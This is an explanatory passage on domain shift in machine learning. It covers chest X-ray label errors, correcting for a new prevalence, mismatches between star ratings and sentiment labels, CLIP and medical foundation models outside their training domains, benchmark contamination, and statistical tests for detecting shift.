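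Two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from CheXpert and from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. Both collections use the same labelling program. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%, and each agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. They accepted at least 75% of the "no finding" labels, but only 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels.

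The sample had 20 images from each of six classes, so five sixths of it had a disease label, whereas "no finding" is the most common label in MIMIC-CXR. Weighting the classes by their shares of the MIMIC-CXR images used in the study would raise agreement to about 69% and 73%, so the unweighted figures do not mean that half of all labels in the collections are wrong.

Some of the disagreement also arose because the images are hard to read. The two radiologists differed from each other on about 20% of the labels. But the software evidently made many mistakes too, since the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label.

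### The same error rates at two prevalences

Take again a model that flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so that its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) are both 0.90. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
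| Precision | 450 / 500 = 0.90 | 45 / 140 = 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

At the second hospital, two out of three alarms are false, although the model tells sick patients from healthy ones as well as it does at the first, with the same AUC.

Another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), does depend on prevalence. As an evaluator lowers the model's threshold, recall rises from 0 to 1 and precision usually falls. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over that range of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.50 at the first hospital and 0.05 at the second. AUPRC may therefore fall simply because the disease is rarer.

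Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on each of four collections and tested them on all four. AUPRC and F1 fell more often and further than AUC. One network trained on PadChest, for example, had an AUC of 0.944 there and 0.646 on CheXpert, while its AUPRC fell from 0.822 to 0.206. Both scores are averages over the six classes. The classes' shares add up to about 1 in each collection, so random guessing would give an average AUPRC of about 0.17 on any of them. A lower chance level therefore can't explain the fall to 0.206, which is only slightly better than random.

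F1 also depends on the thresholds, which Rafferty and Rajan chose on source data and left unchanged. A network trained on the NIH collection had an F1 of 0.758 on NIH images and 0.286 on MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity was 0.999 and its specificity 0.001, so it flagged almost every image for every finding. Its AUC of 0.664 shows that its scores still contained some information about the findings, but almost all of it was lost when the old thresholds were applied.

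These results also suggest that labels don't cause most of the failure. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were labelled with the same program, yet one network's AUC fell from 0.879 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.501 on CheXpert. Another network's AUC fell only from 0.914 on the NIH collection to 0.882 on PadChest, even though the two collections differ in both labelling method and the language of the reports. Radiologists at two hospitals may write their reports differently, so using the same program doesn't guarantee consistent labels. But the images also differed enough that a classifier could identify which of the four collections an image came from almost without error.

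### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, developers can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. Let $p$ be the model's probability that a patient is sick, and let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the prevalence in the source and the target. By Bayes' rule, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}.$$

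Suppose the model was trained at 50% prevalence and gives a patient a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. At a hospital with 5% prevalence, the correction multiplies these odds by 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, giving 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 32%. A doctor who acts on probabilities above 50% would now act only if the original output was above 95%. The correction keeps patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUC.

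The hospital also needs to know its own prevalence, $\pi_t$. A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), cites a method for estimating it from a model's predictions on unlabelled data. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags a share $0.90\pi_t + 0.10(1-\pi_t)$ of patients. If it flags 14%, as at the second hospital in the table, then $\pi_t$ = (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5%.

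Both steps assume that $p(x \mid y)$ is stable, meaning that images of sick patients look the same in both places, as do images of healthy patients. Suppose instead that prevalence falls from 50% to 40% while a new scanner makes the model flag 40% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Out of 1,000 patients, the model now flags 360 of the 400 sick ones and 240 of the 600 healthy ones. With 600 patients flagged, the hospital would estimate a prevalence of (0.60 − 0.10)/0.80 = 62.5%. The correction would then raise a probability of 90% to 94%, even though only 60% of the flagged patients are sick. Using the true prevalence would still give 86%, because the formula can't correct for the scanner's effect.

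The correction can also fail when annotators in the target domain use a looser definition of disease. Positive labels become more common, which looks like a rise in prevalence. The correction then multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, even though the new definition changes only the labels of borderline patients.

### Stars chosen by buyers and labels chosen by readers

Reviewers usually label their own reviews with star ratings, while annotators label social media posts from the text alone. A reviewer who writes "Arrived on Tuesday, does what it should" may give five stars, but an annotator might reasonably label the same text neutral.

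Vega Barajas (2026), in *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol*, compared labels derived from star ratings with annotators' labels on 3,000 student reviews of teachers. Four or more stars counted as positive, two or fewer as negative and anything in between as neutral. The two sets of labels matched for 82% of reviews. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. A classifier that reproduced the star labels perfectly would therefore still disagree with the annotators on about 18% of these reviews. Agreement was worst for neutral reviews, whose star ratings varied widely.

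*Fault of Our Stars* (2026) found a similar rate of mismatch, 18.6%, between ratings and text in reviews of visitor experiences. The mismatches followed patterns, and the two most common were "Conservative Rater" and "Obligatory 5-Star". A classifier can learn consistent patterns like these as if they were part of sentiment, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many training examples.

### What "neutral" means

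Three-star reviews are a poor source of neutral examples. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa model mostly on reviews, counting three stars as neutral. On Amazon reviews, its F1 was 89% for positive, 87% for negative and 54% for neutral. They explain that three stars can mean no opinion, a mixture of praise and complaint, or uncertainty.

To test this, they asked five crowd workers to relabel each sentence in part of SST, the collection of sentences from film reviews. The workers could choose "no sentiment" or "mixed sentiment" as separate answers. Most of the positive and negative sentences kept their labels (83%), but the 229 neutral ones did not:

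| Majority label from the new workers | Sentences previously labelled neutral |
|---|---|
| Positive | 64 |
| Negative | 57 |
| No sentiment | 44 |
| Mixed | 39 |
| No majority | 25 |

The original SST labels also came from readers, so two groups of annotators can disagree about "neutral" even when no star ratings are involved.

To measure how this difference affects a model, Potts and colleagues trained the review-trained model further on increasing numbers of sentences with the new labels. Its F1 for neutral rose steadily on new sentences labelled in the same way but fell sharply on SST, Yelp and Amazon, while its scores for positive and negative stayed high. Learning one definition of neutral evidently made the model worse at applying the other. Half of the new sentences had also been selected as likely to fool an earlier model, but that alone would not explain why the damage was mostly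 limited to the neutral class.

Many review collections avoid the problem by having no neutral class. The widely used IMDB set, for instance, includes reviews with one to four or seven to ten stars out of ten and leaves out those with five or six. A classifier trained on it can label text only as positive or negative. Nearly half of the tweets in the SemEval-2017 test set were neutral, so such a classifier would have an accuracy of only 52% there even if it labelled every positive and negative tweet correctly. If the evaluators removed the neutral tweets first, the same classifier would score 100%. A company can't judge from either figure alone whether the classifier is useful, since that depends on what it plans to do with neutral posts.

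Evaluators can avoid relying on star ratings by having people label reviews from the text alone. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) did this in *What Users Think of Generative AI*. They tested transfer in the opposite direction, applying a sentiment model trained on tweets to app store reviews. Two people labelled 300 of the reviews without seeing the star ratings or the model's answers. The model classified 75.3% of them correctly. The sample had roughly equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews, so the model's accuracy on all the reviews could be different.

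### Telling new labels from new images

A lower score doesn't show whether the labels or the images changed. Ianatchkova separates the recorded label from the patient's true condition, and defines annotation shift as a change in how the label depends on the condition. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't prove annotation shift, because a different scanner can also change $p(y \mid x)$ by making the same disease look different.

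Ianatchkova's thesis proposes training a model in each domain and testing both models in both domains. Suppose two hospitals grade arthritis from 0 to 4. Hospital A counts grade 2 and above as positive, while hospital B also counts grade 1. A model trained at A will tend to predict too low for B's labels, and a model trained at B will tend to predict too high for A's. Ianatchkova measures this by subtracting the share of predictions that are too low from the share that are too high. If the result moves in opposite directions in the two tests, this suggests that the hospitals grade differently.

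The framework also checks whether label proportions differ between the two domains and whether a classifier can tell their images apart. If the classifier can't, a change in the images is less likely to explain the model's failure.

Ianatchkova tested the method on hip X-rays, using this change in the grading rule. The model trained and tested at A already tended to give answers that were too high, by 0.12. Training at A and testing at B lowered this figure to −0.02, while training at B and testing at A raised it to 0.18. Neither removing most of the grade 0 images to change the prevalence nor blurring the images and lowering their contrast produced this pattern.

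This is limited support for the method because the shifts were artificial. When the grading changed, both domains contained the same images, so a classifier could not tell them apart. Images from real hospitals are rarely so similar, and classifiers can identify which collection an X-ray came from almost perfectly. In one of the thesis's simulations, changing how the disease appeared in the data produced errors much like those from a new grading rule. The method also suits only differences in strictness. If B's annotators were simply less consistent, their errors would go both ways and might show no overall direction.

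A more direct test is to have people label the same inputs under both rules, so that the inputs can't cause any difference in the labels. A company could ask the annotators who label its posts to also label a few hundred reviews with the stars hidden, then compare their labels with the ratings. It would need at least two annotators per review to measure how often people disagree when they follow the same instructions. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence of a different rule.

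## What pretraining on broad data changes

Most of the models described so far learned their task from one or a few labelled datasets. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a model suited to many tasks that someone else has pretrained on broad data. Foundation models often lose less accuracy in a new domain, for which there are two main explanations. One is that varied training data teach a model features, such as the shapes of objects, that also work in domains it never trained on. The other is that the training data already included the target domain, so it isn't new to the model.

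Pretraining on broad data may help because the model learns general features, or because the data already included examples like the target. Only general features should help with a rare type of scan or slang coined last month if the training data contained neither. Researchers can test the two explanations by removing everything that resembles the target from the pretraining data and training the model again.

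Much of this work uses CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns an image $I$ into a list of numbers $f(I)$ and another that turns a text $T$ into a list $g(T)$. Training on images with captions raises the similarity

$$\text{sim}(I,T) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}$$

for pairs that belong together and lowers it for pairs that don't. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so researchers train their own versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web.

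### Taking the sketches out

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested CLIP on sketches of the objects in ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every image from CLIP's web training data that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14%.

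This seemed to support the general-features explanation, but the researchers had removed only images close to particular test sketches. Thousands of sketches of other things could still teach a model what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that at least 6.4% of the images left after such pruning were "renditions" (drawings, paintings and similar pictures).

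For the follow-up, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and collected 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained CLIP on this set and on two others of the same size. The table shows accuracy in per cent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
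|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, but its accuracy on photographs didn't fall. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the classifier's threshold allowed about 2% of the "photographs" to be something else, which could be over a million images in the largest set.

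General features still helped. The 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

### Adding other styles back

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) measured how much each explanation contributes. They trained CLIP models on sets of similar size but with different mixtures of styles. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training mostly on photographs, and 30.1% when the training data also included clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles. Adding sketches of the test classes raised it to 44.3%. Other styles therefore closed 10.6 points of the 24.8-point gap, or about 43%, without any sketches. This share depends on the styles, however, and even a varied mixture of other styles didn't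 help much when the test images were doodles.

Adding sketches of only some classes to the training data can make a model slightly worse at recognizing sketches of the others. Accuracy on the classes without sketches was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% for a model trained on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen sketched. Training instead on sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers avoided this problem and raised accuracy to 36.9%. A medical model could learn a similar shortcut if nearly all of its MRI training scans showed brains.

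Ozkan and Boix (2023), in *Multi-domain improves out-of-distribution and data-limited scenarios for medical image analysis*, asked whether a network can recognise something on MRI if it has seen it mostly on other kinds of scan. They trained networks to name the organ in images taken from journal articles. The images covered six modalities, including X-ray, CT and MRI. A network trained on all the modalities together was up to 10% more accurate than networks specialised in one. The training set had only 6,324 images, so training on broad data can help even without web-scale data.

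### Five segmentation models on PET, CT and MRI

PET (positron emission tomography) maps where an injected radioactive tracer collects in the body. The usual tracer is a form of sugar, so the scan shows how active tissues are, and the edges of organs are often blurred. In *How Well Do Segmentation Foundation Models Generalize*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced UMD, a benchmark of 490 PET/CT and 464 PET/MRI examinations. Each patient had both scans in one session, so the benchmark compares the same 13 organs in the same people. The scans were newly collected, so no model could have trained on them.

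They ran five segmentation foundation models without further training. VISTA3D received a number for each organ and SAT received the organ's name. The other three received one point inside the organ, taken from the reference outline. For comparison, the researchers trained nnU-Net on ten labelled cases from outside the benchmark. The table shows mean Dice scores:

| Model | CT | PET of the same patients | MRI | PET of the same patients |
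|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA3D | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| nnInteractive | 0.481 | 0.342 | 0.511 | 0.217 |
| SAM-Med3D-turbo | 0.404 | 0.410 | 0.433 | 0.397 |
| SegVol | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| SAT | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| nnU-Net, ten training cases | 0.686 | 0.605 | 0.652 | 0.560 |

VISTA3D beat nnU-Net on CT, the only modality VISTA3D's developers tested, but all five foundation models did worse than nnU-Net on PET, as the coverage explanation predicts. PET is also somewhat harder even for a network trained on it, since nnU-Net's score fell by 0.08 to 0.09 there, but this accounts for only a small part of VISTA3D's drop.

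Much of the rest may come from preprocessing. The VISTA3D software clipped every scan to a range of about −964 to 1,054, which suits Hounsfield units, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. PET scans often use a scale on which most of the body lies between 0 and 10. On that scale, 0 would become 964/2,018 = 0.478 and 10 would become 974/2,018 = 0.483, so the network would receive an almost uniform grey block. In another common unit, most of the body would be clipped to 1. The score of 0.010 is a good reason not to run VISTA3D on PET with these settings, but it doesn't measure how well the model's features would work on PET with suitable ones.

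SAT's scores are even harder to interpret. Its developers reported 0.756 on CT, 0.838 on MRI and 0.634 on PET in their own tests, so a lack of coverage can't explain scores near zero on all three. According to the appendix, SAT's outlines were saved on the resampled and cropped image, whereas VISTA3D's were mapped back to the original scan. If the scoring program didn't correct for this, even good outlines would have been in the wrong place. For the brain, SAT's mean of 0.0020 and standard deviation of 0.0451 match one perfect score and 489 zeros, which looks more like a technical fault than poor segmentation.

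The results for nnInteractive are better evidence of a real loss, because its software rescales each scan by that scan's own mean and standard deviation. It scored lower on PET than on MRI in 99.5% of examinations. Its liver score fell from 0.821 on MRI to 0.123 on PET, but its brain score rose from 0.641 to 0.786. The brain uses a lot of sugar and stands out brightly on PET, so its higher score there fits the earlier evidence that contrast with the surroundings matters. SAM-Med3D-turbo scored about the same on CT and PET, but well below nnU-Net.

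The CLIP studies separated the effect of training coverage from that of general features, but UMD can't, because nobody retrained these models with and without PET data. Zhang and colleagues therefore call training coverage only one plausible cause.

### A CLIP-based model from CT to MRI

The best-known argument for general features in medical imaging is that a model pretrained on everyday images and captions learns what things are, so a change in grey values should affect it less. *T-Gated Adapter* offers some support. Its CLIP-based model, trained further on CT scans, had a mean Dice score of 0.366 on ten MRI volumes, compared with 0.224 for a conventional network trained on the same scans.

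The paper gives no CT score for the conventional network, so we don't know how far its score fell. A CT score of 0.80 would mean it fell far more than the CLIP-based model's, while a score of 0.40 might mean the network was simply weaker to begin with. The two models differ in design as well as pretraining, and CLIP's web images may have included MRI scans.

The CLIP-based model's own scores are more informative. It scored 0.704 on new CT volumes from the training collection and 0.513 on CT volumes from the collection that supplied the MRI scans. Changing the collection lowered the score by 0.19, and changing from CT to MRI within the new collection lowered it by another 0.15. These differences are imprecise because each test had only ten volumes, but broad pretraining evidently didn't prevent a drop even between CT collections.

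### Image-text models on several kinds of medical image

Models pretrained on medical images and captions also vary widely in performance between modalities. In *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared five such models on eleven zero-shot tests. Their own model had an average balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) of 0.674, and the other four averaged between 0.515 and 0.594.

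The scores behind these averages vary widely. On a test of skin images, their model scored 0.819 and the others 0.178 to 0.389. On pneumonia in X-rays, their model came last with 0.722, while the best scored 0.911. All five were poor at distinguishing 19 types of tissue under the microscope, scoring 0.071 to 0.246, where guessing would give 0.053. A good average, or a good score on X-rays, is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another modality. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show whether coverage caused the differences.

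These models match images with captions and don't hold conversations. General chat assistants are harder to evaluate because some, such as GPT-5, answered many medical image questions correctly after researchers removed the images. An assistant's score on MRI questions may therefore partly measure how well it guesses from the wording, so evaluators should run the same questions without the images before comparing modalities.

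### Prompted language models and ordinary sentiment

A prompted language model works from an instruction, such as "label this text positive or negative", without a labelled training set, so it has no source domain in the usual sense. Its pretraining text probably includes many product reviews and social media posts, and that coverage alone could make it good at labelling both.

In the *BESSTIE* tests on reviews and Reddit comments, Mistral Small did better without fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on the other kind of text. A company that has labelled reviews but no labelled posts may therefore get better results on posts by prompting a language model than by fine-tuning it on the reviews.

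Prompted models can be very accurate on plainly stated opinions. In Haman's tests, low-cost models made few mistakes on average except on sarcastic posts. However, other language models wrote those posts, in a style that may be unusually familiar to the tested models. Real posts contain more typing errors, mixed feelings and references to very recent events.

New words provide a natural version of the CLIP experiment, because text from before a model's training cutoff contains almost no words coined after it. In the Korean tests described earlier, language models defined far fewer of the newer words than of the older ones, which suggests that coverage matters a lot. But an example sentence helped with the newer words, so the general skill of working out meaning from context made up for some of the missing coverage.

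### How fine-tuning can undo the breadth

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters to lower its loss on the source data. If the source contains only photographs, losing a feature that matters only for sketches does not raise that loss, so changes that help with photographs can damage the feature.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a version of CLIP on five collections of images, each with several domains. They fine-tuned the model on all but one domain and tested it on the one left out. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 71.5% to 65.5%. It lowered accuracy most where the pretrained model was already good, as on PACS, a collection of photographs and artwork, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 85.2%. It helped where the pretrained model was poor, as on images from wildlife cameras, where accuracy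 rose from 33.2% to 39.0%.

Methods that keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one do better. One of them, CLIPood, averages the parameters of the two models and adds a penalty based on the pretrained text encoder. CLIPood reached 78.1%, while a model also trained on the target domain reached 86.8%.

Teterwak and colleagues then asked which images the fine-tuned models got right. The best predictor was the similarity between an image and its correct label before fine-tuning. CLIPood scored 84.7% on images with high similarity and 57.1% on the rest. The low-similarity images were partly harder in themselves, often because the object was small. The model trained on the target domain also did worse on them (75.8% against 91.0%), but CLIPood trailed that model by 19 points on these images and by only 6 on the others. Fine-tuning on other domains apparently did little to make up for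 what the model had not learned in pretraining. Having a similar picture in the pretraining data was a weaker predictor, so such pictures help mainly when the model has also learned to connect them with the right words.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, made a CLIP model forget some domains and then fine-tuned it. To make it forget, they trained its image network until a classifier could no longer distinguish images in DomainNet, a collection in six styles, from random noise. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, while ordinary training alone lowered it to 49.7%. The method is cruder than leaving the images out of pretraining, because it also lowered accuracy on everyday photographs.

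Fine-tuning this model on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet to 69.8% but lowered its average over the 33 datasets from 45.5% to 43.6%. Mixing the 595,000 captioned images into the fine-tuning data raised the average to 49.0% instead. Domain-adversarial training gave a lower average than ordinary fine-tuning, with or without the added images. Son and colleagues argue that forcing a broadly pretrained model to ignore domains makes it discard useful knowledge about them.

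Adding a modality to a medical model can cause the same kind of damage. Bappy and colleagues avoid it by freezing every existing parameter and adding a separate set for each new modality. An X-ray then passes through the same calculations as before, so its features can't change and the model keeps its old abilities. However, the software must know each image's modality.

A model pretrained on broad data can still benefit from local training. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on CT scans and radiology reports. Retraining it with a local hospital's data raised its average AUC on that hospital's scans from 0.705 to 0.821. Part of the reason may be that hospitals label scans differently, and a model can't learn one hospital's standard from more scans collected elsewhere. When Chinese radiologists reread scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia in CT-RATE, a public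 collection, they considered only 33.9% of them reportable by local standards.

### When the training data are unknown

The theory of domain shift assumes that evaluators can sample from the source domain. The Ben-David bound compares source inputs with target inputs, and importance weights divide an input's probability in the target domain by its probability in the source domain. If a developer doesn't disclose a model's pretraining data, evaluators can't calculate either for the model's full training data. A hospital might fine-tune a foundation model on X-rays and regard MRI as a new domain, although the model may have seen thousands of MRI scans in pretraining.

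Searching for exact copies of the test data is not enough, as the CLIP studies showed for images. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a similar problem with text. It searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded test questions. Fine-tuning on rewordings, at about the rate they naturally occur, raised scores on unseen questions from the reasoning benchmark MuSR by 10 to 11 points. In a related experiment, training on half of a benchmark improved scores on the other half but generally not on other benchmarks of the same kind. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with one benchmark's style.

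When the pretraining data are secret, auditors have to rely on indirect signs, such as the order of a benchmark's questions. A model that has never trained on the benchmark should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied this test to 12 combinations of model and benchmark and found a significant preference for the published order in two. One of these was probably a false alarm, because an unrelated model showed the same preference and the preference vanished when the auditors reordered the questions. That benchmark groups its questions by microscope slide, which may make the published order more predictable even to a model that has never trained on it.

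Collecting new test data, as the UMD researchers did, rules out exact copies of it in the training data. But *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a study of models that forecast time series, found that familiarity from pretraining still affected results on data recorded after every model's release. The same applies to scans and posts. VISTA3D was trained on abdominal CT, so a good score on abdominal CT scans taken tomorrow would be weak evidence of how well it would do on a type of scan missing from its training data.

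## Detecting a shift from unlabelled target data

Evaluators often have plenty of unlabelled scans or posts from the target domain. They can check for a shift by comparing these with a reference set, a sample of the data on which the developers validated the model. They can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, compare the features of the inputs, or compare the model's outputs. These comparisons don't require the pretraining data, which the developers of a foundation model may keep secret.

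### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The evaluator labels equal numbers of source and target inputs with their domain, shuffles them, sets some aside, and trains a classifier on the rest. The evaluator then measures the classifier's accuracy on the held-out inputs and calculates how likely that accuracy would be by chance. If the two domains have the same distribution of inputs, no classifier can be expected to beat 50%.

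Suppose a company holds out 100 reviews and 100 posts, and its domain classifier gets 120 of the 200 right. If the domains were identical, accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/200} = 0.035$. The result is therefore

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.035} \approx 2.8$$

standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce a result this high about 0.2% of the time, so the domains almost certainly differ.

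The classifier's error rate $\varepsilon$ also gives a distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the proxy A-distance, which approximates a simpler relative of the divergence in the Ben-David bound:

$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon) = 2(1 - 2 \times 0.40) = 0.4.$$

It is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

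The company needs both numbers because $z$ depends heavily on the sample size. An accuracy of 51% on 20,000 held-out inputs also gives a $z$ of 2.8, but the distance is only 0.04. An accuracy of 60% on 50 inputs gives the same distance as the example, 0.4, but a $z$ of 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 60% would detect the difference in about 89% of tests with 200 held-out inputs and 41% of tests with 50, at the usual 5% significance level. Holding out more inputs leaves fewer for training, which can make the classifier less accurate.

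With this method, the evaluator can look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigned to the target, which often reveals what has changed. But the method misses any difference that the classifier can't represent. *Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis by Transferring Multi-source Knowledge* (2021) uses a bag-of-words classifier to find the source domain closest to a target. Such a classifier gives "not bad, actually good" and "not good, actually bad" the same score, because they contain the same words.

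The distance can help a company choose between source domains. Blitzer and colleagues found that a measure of domain similarity correlated with how well sentiment classifiers adapted from one kind of product to another. But the distance depends on the features, and better features don't always make it smaller. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) introduced features that worked well on four collections of text and images, but these features increased the proxy A-distance on a spam collection, reduced it on a set of news articles, and had mixed effects on the other two.

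### Comparing features

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, does not require a new classifier. A pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. A formula called a kernel then assigns a similarity to every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$. A common choice is

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma},$$

which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two source inputs, plus the average between two target inputs, minus twice the average between a source input and a target input.

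Suppose these averages are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The squared MMD is then 0.80 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.30. If the two sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To check whether 0.30 could be due to chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the domain labels and recalculates the value. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.30 or more, the p-value is about 0.003. This is the probability of getting a value at least that large when the domains are the same.

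An MMD of 0.30 has no intuitive meaning, unlike a classifier's accuracy. MMD is also slow to calculate for large samples, because the number of input pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. For example, Gretton and colleagues note that a quadratic kernel can't distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how often extreme values occur. The exponential kernel above can detect any difference in the features if the sample is large enough. But if the network that computes the features discards some property of the image, such as fine noise, no kernel can recover it.

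### Comparing the model's outputs

The easiest test uses predictions the model already makes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months and then flags 5% during one week in January. Since the model hasn't changed, the X-rays it receives must have. This method is called black-box shift detection because it needs only the model's outputs, not its internal features.

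Lipton and colleagues prove that under a pure prevalence shift, the proportions of the predicted labels change if and only if those of the true labels do. The proof assumes that every class in the target also occurs in the source, and that the model's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often each true class receives each predicted label. With two classes, such as sick and healthy patients, it is invertible if both occur in the source and the model flags sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

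*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested a version that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the predicted probabilities for each class. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 30% of reference images and 55% of target images score below 0.2, the gap at that point is 25 percentage points. Running one test per class increases the chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten classes, at least one p-value must be below 0.005, instead of 0.05, to indicate a shift.

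Tests on a model's outputs miss changes that don't affect those outputs, and they can also miss two changes that cancel out. For example, a model might flag 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at a hospital where half the patients are sick, so it flags half of all patients. At a second hospital, only 20% are sick, but a different scanner makes the model flag 40% of the healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, it now flags 18 sick and 32 healthy ones, which is still half. A test on the predicted labels would find no difference, although accuracy has fallen from 90% to 66%. A test on the predicted probabilities might still find a difference.

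### How many examples the tests need

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered the test images in several ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. The table shows the percentage of shifts that each method detected, by number of target images:

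| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Output labels only | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The domain classifier did badly on small samples, partly because it used half of the images for training. It might have needed fewer images if it had started from a pretrained network.

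The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 100 images, the test on output probabilities detected 82% of large shifts but 14% of small ones. It detected only 7% of the shifts that removed images of one class, even though black-box shift detection was designed for changes in class proportions. However, some of these shifts removed only a tenth of the images in one of ten classes, or about 1% of the data.

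A test on 100 images that finds no shift is weak evidence that the domains match. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that larger samples generally help, but that the same detector can behave differently with another model or another shift. No single sample size is therefore enough for every case.

### Telling a new prevalence from a new scanner

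Knowing that something has changed doesn't tell a hospital which repair to use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance drift*, combined two of these tests to separate prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of both. The method needs a labelled reference set but no target labels:

1. Compare the reference and target sets using both MMD on image features and the test on output probabilities. If neither finds a significant difference, stop.
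2. Estimate the target prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, call the change a prevalence shift.
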